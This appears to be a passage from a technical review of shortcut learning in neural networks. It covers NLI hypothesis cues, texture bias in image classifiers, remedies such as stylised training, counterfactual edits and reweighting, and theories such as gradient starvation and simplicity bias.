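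The reversal shows that models use function words, but not whether they use them as shortcuts, because deleting a negation also changes what the hypothesis means. Even a model that understood the original perfectly would then be likely to give the wrong label. Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contained a negation, compared with none of the cue-free ones. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so more words may have remained after the deletions.

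The new MNLI-style items may also exaggerate MNLI's problem with cues. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them, compared with 54.3% on MNLI and 41.9% on the cue-free items. This agrees with Proebsting and Poliak's finding that language models write hypotheses with stronger cues than people do. Most items also had only one volunteer's label, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages.

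A model can also keep its accuracy because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine that come with passages of evidence. Their classifier, using only the wording of the questions, did no better than always choosing the more common answer. Yet when they deleted the evidence, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. The models had probably already learned much of the biomedicine. High retention means that the remaining words are enough for the model, but finding out why requires a further test.

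### Removing a cue but keeping the meaning

Deleting every noun or function word leaves sentences that nobody would write. *UNMASK* describes a more careful procedure, in which one language model rewrites an example to remove a suspected cue and another checks that the correct label is unchanged. If the classifier then gives a lower probability to the label associated with the cue, it was probably using the cue. People who checked 100 of the accepted edits agreed that 94 kept their label.

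The procedure tested ten cues that predict labels in MNLI's training data. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high with this combination as without it.

These edits can change properties of a sentence other than the suspected cue. When several suspected cues occurred together, the procedure removed them all, so the measured effect may be larger than any one cue's contribution.

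The requirement to keep the label also limits what the test can find. In film reviews, the test found that BERT relied on none of 13 features linked to praise or criticism. *UNMASK* treats this as the correct result, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. But an editor who removes a word of praise will usually have to add another to keep the review positive, so even a classifier that only counted such words could pass the test.

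## Experiments that change the training

The tests described so far examine trained models. They can identify the cue a model uses but not why the model learned it. To look for causes, researchers change one part of the training, such as the images, the labels or the architecture, and measure how the resulting model differs. Many of these changes are also meant to reduce shortcut learning, so their effect on ordinary accuracy matters too.

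### Photographs with the surface of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ResNet-50 relied on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the label. A style-transfer program gave each photograph the surface of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, kept its outline but had brushstrokes instead of fur. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network could not do well on them just by getting used to one program's output.

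BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, served as a check on the new images. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

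BagNets with smaller patches lost more accuracy, so small patches are much less informative in the stylised images. But brushstrokes can also cover local shapes such as an eye, which means the result doesn't show that only texture disappeared.

Training on the stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that features learned from stylised images carry over well to photographs. But they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

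They also combined the two kinds of image. The next table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction was correct. The detection score, out of 100, measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in other photographs and draws boxes around them.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 |
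| Stylised | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a shape-based network should be better at detection because bounding boxes follow objects' outlines. But the network trained on stylised images alone did no better at detection, despite its shape bias of 81%. Either shape bias doesn't help detection by itself, or the network's worse performance on ordinary photographs cancelled the benefit. The network in the last row also had more training than the one in the first, which could explain its small gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet.

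The stylised training made ResNet-50 more resistant to several kinds of noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried except blur, although it had never trained on any of them. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 artificial corruptions such as fog and noise, training on both stylised and ordinary images reduced errors for 13 of the corruptions and lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues' explanation is that noise, rain and snow spoil an object's texture but leave its shape fairly intact.

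### Shape bias or varied images

Style transfer also makes the training images far more varied, and variety alone could make a network robust. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape bias from that of variety by training networks on edge maps, line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep an object's contours and remove its texture without adding new styles.

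They trained smaller networks (ResNet-18) on 20 ImageNet classes, in most cases first on the altered images and then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those classifications, and the networks' average accuracy on photographs with the 15 corruptions.

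| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

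Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, because it gave more shape answers and lost more accuracy when they shuffled squares of the image. By the usual formula it was less shape-biased (75% against 94%), because it also gave more texture answers. Their conclusion holds by either measure, because edge maps greatly increased shape bias but left the network slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs than ordinary training did. The most robust network was trained on the blended images, which kept some natural texture, and it had one of the lowest shape biases.

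Mummadi and colleagues also took the styles from other photographs instead of paintings, and this worked nearly as well. They conclude that stylisation helps because it varies the images' appearance while keeping them fairly close to natural photographs, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because edge maps look nothing like photographs, and training on them may have done harm that hid a small benefit from using shape.

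### Crops, colours and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. Using images with separate shape and texture labels, they trained one copy each of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify shape and another copy of each to classify texture.

One of the three datasets came from research on human vision. Each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's, and the large letter counted as the shape. Because both cues are letters, neither is harder to recognise in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. A CNN can therefore learn shape easily when the labels require it.

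Networks can classify ordinary photographs without relying on shape, and Hermann and colleagues suspected that a standard step in training makes shape even less useful. Before each use of a photograph, the training program usually cuts out a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it to full size. Such a crop of a cat might show only fur. When the researchers used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other CNNs also became more shape-biased. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, because random crops help a network generalise to new photographs.

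Other changes work in the opposite direction. The next table shows what happened when Hermann and colleagues added them to ResNet-50's training one after another. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Change added to the training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Sketch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
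| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Alterations to more of the images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The final network favoured shape even though it was not trained on any stylised images. It labelled 38.3% of conflict images by shape, up from 11.7%, so its score did not rise merely because it had become worse at recognising textures. Its score was still far below people's 95.9%.

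The first two changes raised shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy. The later ones more than doubled shape bias but lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly six points. They hardly improved accuracy on sketches, since most of the improvement there had come from changing the colours. Pushing shape bias as high as possible would therefore do little to help a network recognise drawings.

### Labels, objectives and attention

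Hermann and colleagues also tested indirectly whether ImageNet's many dog breeds push networks towards texture, by training networks on objectives that don't need labels. In one, the network must work out how far a photograph has been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). In another, called SimCLR, it learns to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same photograph. They then kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained only a classifier on top, using ImageNet's labels.

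ResNet-50's shape bias in this comparison was 21.9% after ordinary training, 32.3% after the rotation task and 37.0% after SimCLR. But SimCLR also distorts colours and blurs images. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations during ordinary training with labels, shape bias reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective. The rotation and SimCLR networks still favoured texture, even though their convolutional layers had never received breed labels. The breed labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of texture bias, but they may still contribute, because the final classifier learned from them.

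Architecture also made a small difference. When trained on the rotation task, for example, AlexNet had a shape bias of 47.0%, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. But replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, lowered its shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the visual system of primates scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most.

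### A square with stripes

The letter experiment forced each network to learn one cue, so it doesn't show which cue a network would learn if both predicted the label perfectly. *CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, tests this with simple images 28 pixels wide. In the 5,000 training images, every square has stripes and every circle has dots, so a network can solve the task by shape or by texture. The test images include squares with dots and circles with stripes, as well as images with only one of the cues.

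Kayyam trained a CNN, a small vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network with no convolutional filters. All three learned the task almost perfectly. When shape and texture conflicted, their answers followed texture, and accuracy by shape fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and removal tests agreed. Kayyam concludes that texture bias is a property of convolutional architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Kayyam's explanation is that local filters favour fine detail and pooling discards the spatial relationships that make up a shape.

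The other two networks are a problem for this conclusion. A multilayer perceptron has no local filters or pooling, and Kayyam says that any reliance on texture must therefore come from the data alone. If the perceptron also does better with texture than with shape, convolution is not necessary for the bias. The transformer is less clear evidence because it first cuts the image into patches, which may introduce a local bias.

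The images themselves may favour texture. A circle that just fits inside a square differs from it only in the corners, about a fifth of the square's area, whereas stripes and dots differ across the whole object. In a similar test, Wolff and Wolff's small ResNets tended to rely on whichever feature covered more pixels. Limited receptive fields are a less likely explanation here than in a large photograph, because the images are only 28 pixels wide and a shallow CNN's receptive field can cover most of an object after a few layers.

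Kayyam repeated the experiment with textured images of handwritten digits and clothing, which have more varied outlines, and again found a bias towards texture. This makes the result more general, but doesn't establish that shape and texture were equally easy to detect. The images with large and small letters would make a fairer test if both letters predicted the label during training and indicated different labels in testing. Repeating this with different letter sizes would show whether CNNs rely more on the small letters even when the large ones are just as visible.

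There is some evidence that architecture matters. Kayyam also trained a "sparse" CNN, in which fewer internal features are active at once. It relied more on shape in the squares and circles, but not in the digits or clothing. Stylised training hardly improved networks' scores on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams, which independently supports Kayyam's criticism of data-based remedies. SigLIP's high score suggests that other training can teach the ability the anagrams test, at least to transformers.

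The experiments rule out the strongest versions of both the architecture and training explanations. Training on stylised images shows that convolution doesn't make a preference for texture unavoidable. But Hermann and colleagues showed only that CNNs can learn shape, which leaves open whether the architecture influences which cue they prefer when both work. Burgert and colleagues also found that modern training methods and newer architectures can reduce a network's reliance on local shape, so the two explanations are compatible.

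### Editing sentences to change the label

For text, researchers can ask people to write examples that would expose a shortcut. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to edit texts as little as possible while making a different label correct. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" to the contradiction "Students are on the soccer field."

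Workers edited the hypothesis in each of about 1,670 SNLI training pairs to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. Counting the original, this gave five versions of every pair, or 8,300 in all. Other workers checked the labels. Each edit took about four minutes and cost 65 cents, plus 15 cents for each check.

Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT models trained on these pairs and on ordinary SNLI pairs.

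| Training pairs | Ordinary SNLI test (%) | Edited premises (%) | Edited hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

On pairs with edited premises, training on the small edited dataset worked better than training on sixty times as much ordinary data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on the ordinary test after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on the edited set, where the majority-class baseline was 34.7%. This drop is partly due to the design of the edited set, in which three of the five versions of each pair have the same hypothesis with three different labels.

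The edited test pairs were made by the same procedure as the edited training pairs, which favours models trained on the edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used a more demanding test, MultiNLI. RoBERTa did no better on it after training on the 8,300 edited and original pairs than after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. They also used an existing test set that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each MultiNLI hypothesis. On this set, the model trained with the edits did worse than the model trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, and worse even than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs.

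An edited sentence also repeats most of the original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues think that adding edited pairs to the original pairs may help simply because they add variety, which ordinary new pairs provide more of.

### Why edits can teach a new shortcut

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a more specific explanation. In one of their examples, the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is entailed. A worker makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then occurs equally often with each label, so a classifier that counts words would ignore them all. This is right for "lady" but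 wrong for "two", because changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false.

The same point has been proved for a simple linear model. If editors change every feature that should determine the label, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some of these features, the model treats the rest as spurious too. When the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model makes larger errors than one trained on unedited data.

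To test this on SNLI, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. The table's columns show accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training examples | Words inserted (%) | Words replaced (%) | Negation changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on any one type of edit improved accuracy on new examples of that type but reduced it on the others. The model trained on inserted words lost 14 points on changes of negation. Mixing more types of edit in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MultiNLI, which supports the explanation. Joshi and He also found that the workers' edits had strengthened two familiar SNLI cues, word overlap and negation.

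The results were better for film reviews than for NLI. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT scored about four to five points higher on tweets, restaurant reviews and reviews of other products when it was trained on edited film reviews rather than the same number of ordinary ones. Editors usually had to change many expressions in a long review, which may have given the model a wider range of useful features, but the comparison with NLI doesn't test this explanation.

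### Removing easy examples

Designers can also remove examples that a model can solve with a shortcut. A program called AFLite automates this. It represents each example with features from a pretrained model, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset, and tests them on the rest. It deletes the examples they most often get right, then repeats the process. Designers do not have to identify the cues themselves, but AFLite cannot distinguish examples that are easy because of an artefact from those that are easy for legitimate reasons. Deleting examples can also create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned about the word "no".

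Nie and colleagues used human writers instead to build ANLI. A writer sees a premise and a target label, writes a hypothesis, and immediately learns how a trained model would label the pair. The dataset's test examples are those that the model mislabels and whose target labels other people confirm. The researchers then train a stronger model and start another round. Writers have a reason to avoid obvious cues, because the model could use them to label the pair correctly.

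This fits Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's finding that models which answered directly lost a larger share of their performance on ANLI than on MultiNLI when the nouns were missing. But Huang and colleagues point out that the examples target the weaknesses of particular models. A cue that those models had not learned could remain in the dataset, and a later model might learn it.

### Training against a biased model

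A third approach keeps the data but gives less importance to examples that the shortcut already solves. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, first train a classifier that sees only the hypothesis $h$ and estimates the probability $P(y \mid h)$ of the correct label $y$. They then train the main model on full pairs and give each pair the weight

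$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \epsilon}$$

Suppose 200 hypotheses contain "nobody", and 186 of the pairs are contradictions, 7 are neutral and 7 are entailments. If $\epsilon$ is 0 and the classifier estimates these proportions correctly, each contradiction has a weight of 1/0.93, or 1.08, and each of the other pairs has a weight of 1/0.035, or 28.6. The total weight of each label is then 200, so the word no longer predicts the label. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the weights more equal. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rare pairs have a weight of 7.6, which limits the effect of errors in the classifier's estimates.

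The table shows results for an NLI model trained on SNLI. "Hard" examples are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. For the SICK and JOCI datasets, people only judged existing sentence pairs.

| Training | SNLI (%) | Hard SNLI (%) | SICK (%) | JOCI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.0 | 73.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 83.6 | 76.0 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 78.9 | 75.4 | 52.7 | 46.2 |

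The milder correction did better on all four tests than the stronger one, but it still lowered SNLI accuracy by 3.4 points while raising accuracy elsewhere by one to two points. The gain on JOCI was larger with training on MultiNLI, where setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised accuracy from 41.2% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that MultiNLI's hypothesis cues predicted the wrong labels on JOCI, so ignoring them could improve accuracy more.

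A related method, called a product of experts, combines the two models' predictions during training. If the biased model gives label $k$ the probability $b_k$ and the main model gives it $m_k$, the combined probability and the loss are

$$p_k = \frac{b_k\, m_k}{\sum_j b_j\, m_j}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y$$

Training changes only the main model, which is then tested alone. Suppose the main model starts by giving every label a probability of 1/3, so that the combined probability $p_k$ equals the biased model's probability $b_k$. Each training example raises the main model's score for the correct label $y$ in proportion to $1 - p_y$, which would be 0.67 in ordinary training. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.93, this value is only 0.07. If the biased model gives it 0.03, the value is 0.97. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

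Both methods depend on the biased model using the cue and little else. A hypothesis-only classifier may also use legitimate knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and training then does less to teach the main model that knowledge. The classifier also cannot detect word overlap between the two sentences, so using a product of experts to counter the overlap heuristic requires a biased model that takes a measure of overlap as input.

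### Retraining the last layer

In many cases, a model may already have the right features but give them too little weight, although these methods assume that it must learn something new. Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of conventionally trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, then trained linear classifiers on their internal features to identify the shape in cue-conflict images. With features from the last convolutional layer, the classifiers were 77.9% accurate for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The networks' features therefore contained much of the information about shape, even though the networks did not use it to classify images.

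Mummadi and colleagues took an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and tuned only its normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each feature, leaving its filters unchanged. Tuning on stylised images raised the number of conflict images it classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. Tuning on blurred photographs raised its accuracy on such photographs from 43% to 77%.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a remedy for shortcut learning called last-layer retraining. They train a network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a smaller set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. The network keeps its features but learns new weights for combining them.

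In the hypothetical task, the cue is right 90% of the time and the intended feature 85%. Let $c$ and $f$ be +1 or −1 according to the label that the cue and the feature indicate. A last layer that combines them optimally gives the score $2.2c + 1.7f$, so the cue determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Retraining that layer on data where the cue is uninformative reduces the cue's weight to zero, and the model then follows the feature. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on the original data but rises from 10% to 85% on data where the cue is usually wrong. Retraining the last layer cannot help a model that never learned the feature, because the layer has only the cue to use.

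Retraining only the last layer may be less effective for global shape. ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions just before that layer, and Hermann and colleagues found that shape was harder to recover after the averaging than before it. A new last layer cannot restore information that the averaging has removed.

### What designers need to know first

Some remedies require designers to identify the shortcut in advance, while others need only a rough idea of where it might be. For each remedy, the table lists what designers must know and how ordinary accuracy changes. The rows come from different models and datasets, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

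| Remedy | What designers must know | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised images only | That texture is the shortcut | −15.9 |
| Stylised and ordinary images, then ordinary | That texture is the shortcut | +0.6 |
| Distorted colours and blur | Which changes leave the label intact | +0.2 |
| All of Hermann and colleagues' changes | Which changes leave the label intact | −5.5 |
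| Edited sentence pairs | Which edits change the label | −4.3 |
| Weights from a hypothesis-only model | That the cue is in the hypothesis | −3.4 to −8.0 |

Last-layer retraining requires the most specific knowledge of the cue, because designers must find or make examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated. AFLite and the procedure behind ANLI require the least, but AFLite reduces the amount of training data and the ANLI procedure requires more work from the people who write the examples. A product of experts requires less knowledge than last-layer retraining but more than the other two. Designers who cannot name the cue could use a deliberately weak model as the biased one, assuming it will learn little besides shortcuts, but they would then also discount examples that are easy without a shortcut.

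A loss of ordinary accuracy doesn't by itself count against a remedy, because a model that stops using a cue should do worse on a test where that cue helps, as in the hypothetical task. But this makes it hard to choose how strong a remedy should be. Judged by SNLI accuracy alone, Zhang and colleagues' method works best when the weights are left equal. They could see the advantage of $\epsilon = 0.1$ only because they had other datasets on which the cues were less useful. So even a method that doesn't require designers to name the shortcut during training needs a test on which the shortcut fails.

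## Why standard training favours the easier cue

In real photographs and sentences, nobody knows exactly how well each cue predicts the label or how easily a network can learn it. Theorists therefore study mathematical models and artificial datasets whose features they design. In the hypothetical task, the network relied on the 90% cue because it predicted the label better than the 85% feature did. It is harder to explain why a network would rely on one feature when another predicts the label equally well or better.

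### How a solved example loses its influence

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a network needs only one output score, $f$. The margin of an example with label $y$ is $m = yf$, which is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. For a model that adds up two weighted features, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient for the second weight is

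$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\,\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{m}}$$

The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ depends on the margin but not on which feature produced it. It is 0.5 at $m = 0$, 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.018 at $m = 4$. Once the first feature alone has raised an example's margin to 4, that example's contribution to the second weight's gradient is about 28 times smaller than it was at the start.

The training signal never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast as the margin grows that longer training helps little. Suppose a single weight multiplies a feature of size 1, and training takes very small steps. Raising the margin from 0 to 4 takes about 58 units of training time, and raising it from 4 to 8 takes about 2,930.

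Examples that the first feature gets wrong continue to influence training. A model that uses only a cue with 90% accuracy settles at 90% confidence, giving a margin of 2.2 where the cue is right and −2.2 where it is wrong. The factor that scales each example's gradient is then 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, so the exceptions supply half of the total training signal although they are a tenth of the data. A second feature that gets them right can therefore still gain weight. It will go unlearned only if the cue has almost no exceptions or the model fits them another way, such as by memorising them.

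### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of networks trained with cross-entropy.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line fits through a narrow gap between the classes. The network then separates them by the horizontal coordinate alone, even though its boundary runs very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard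 methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that there are two classes, that only two features interact, and that the network is so wide that training barely changes any single weight. The output of such a network changes almost linearly with its weights, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights. Its behaviour depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.

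Each feature has a strength $s$, which grows with the feature's size and the number of examples that contain it. The trained network's response to the feature is $z$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing $s_1$ lowers $z_2$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the two features overlap slightly in the same examples. Their theorem concerns the response at the end of training, with a penalty on large weights, so it applies to what the network finally uses as well as how fast it learns.

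One proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ on large outputs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for a single example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, so using an easy feature to push the margin to 4 brings no benefit.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where a ResNet-50 had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy averaged 94.6% but was only 40.4% on the group it classified worst. A variant of spectral decoupling with four settings to tune raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Hair colour is visible in the photographs and determines the label, so the network had a predictive feature available even during ordinary training.

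Pezeshki and colleagues' other main test is weaker evidence for starvation. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Networks scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and a network could prefer it for that reason alone. The researchers also tuned the settings on the test distribution, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

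### Simple features and complicated ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies features that differ in complexity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side of a threshold. In a 5-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

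One of their datasets has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which breaks its link with the label. Doing this to the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while doing it to all 49 others at once did not change its answers. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. All of them could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

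The networks favoured the linear feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every other feature was a 7-slab that predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes relied only on the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. When the linear feature was removed, they again reached 100%.

According to the gradient argument, the networks should have learned to use the slabs from the examples that the linear feature got wrong. They probably memorised most of those examples instead, since their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone could provide.

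Shah and colleagues also made pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs used the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though GoogLeNet could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue. But the digit was also more predictive in practice, so this version of the experiment can't show whether the networks relied on it because it was simpler or because it was more accurate.

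The definition of simplicity is hard to apply to fur or an outline, because the straight pieces are hard to count. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several rival definitions of a simple feature. Under these definitions, a simple feature is one that varies slowly across inputs, needs few parameters, has a short description, or is easy for a linear classifier to read from an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, but they could rank texture and shape differently.

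### Predictivity and availability

A feature's strength in the theory of gradient starvation mixes two properties, how well the feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, vary the two separately. (Hermann also led the 2019 study of crops and colours.)

Each of their artificial examples starts from two numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Both follow bell curves centred on one side of zero for one class and on the other side for the other class. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

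$$\rho = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z)\big)$$

If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, a centre 1.28 away from zero gives a predictivity of 90%, and a centre 1.04 away gives 85%.

A program builds the network's input by multiplying each of the two numbers by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and adding the results. It can change a feature's availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature by a constant, so it takes up more of the input. Nesting passes the feature through one or more layers of a random network, so the trained network has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it. Neither operation changes how well the original number predicts the label.

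Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and compute a reliance score that is 1 if the answers depend only on the shortcut and −1 if they depend only on the core feature. The shortcut bias is the difference:

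$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

For example, suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%. At the correlation they used between the features (0.6 within each class), the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. A network that gives them equal weight therefore has a positive bias, even though it doesn't favour the shortcut outright.

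When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. At a predictivity of 85%, with the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, networks with more layers had a larger bias toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

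They then represented the two features in images. The shortcut determined the colour of a circle, the core feature determined the colour of a square, and the size of each object represented how available its feature was. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour predicted the class less reliably. Wolff and Wolff had found a similar effect of area in their artificial images, but this experiment compares the effect with what an optimal classifier would do.

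### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, which uses the neural tangent kernel:

1. They replace the network with a very wide one that has two layers, because its kernel has a known formula. For a linear network, the kernel multiplies two inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. For a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, it depends on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them in a more complicated way.
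2. They find the kernel's eigenfunctions. These are patterns of output that the kernel only rescales, each by a number called its eigenvalue. The linear kernel has one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue on these data, and an approximation of the ReLU kernel has two.
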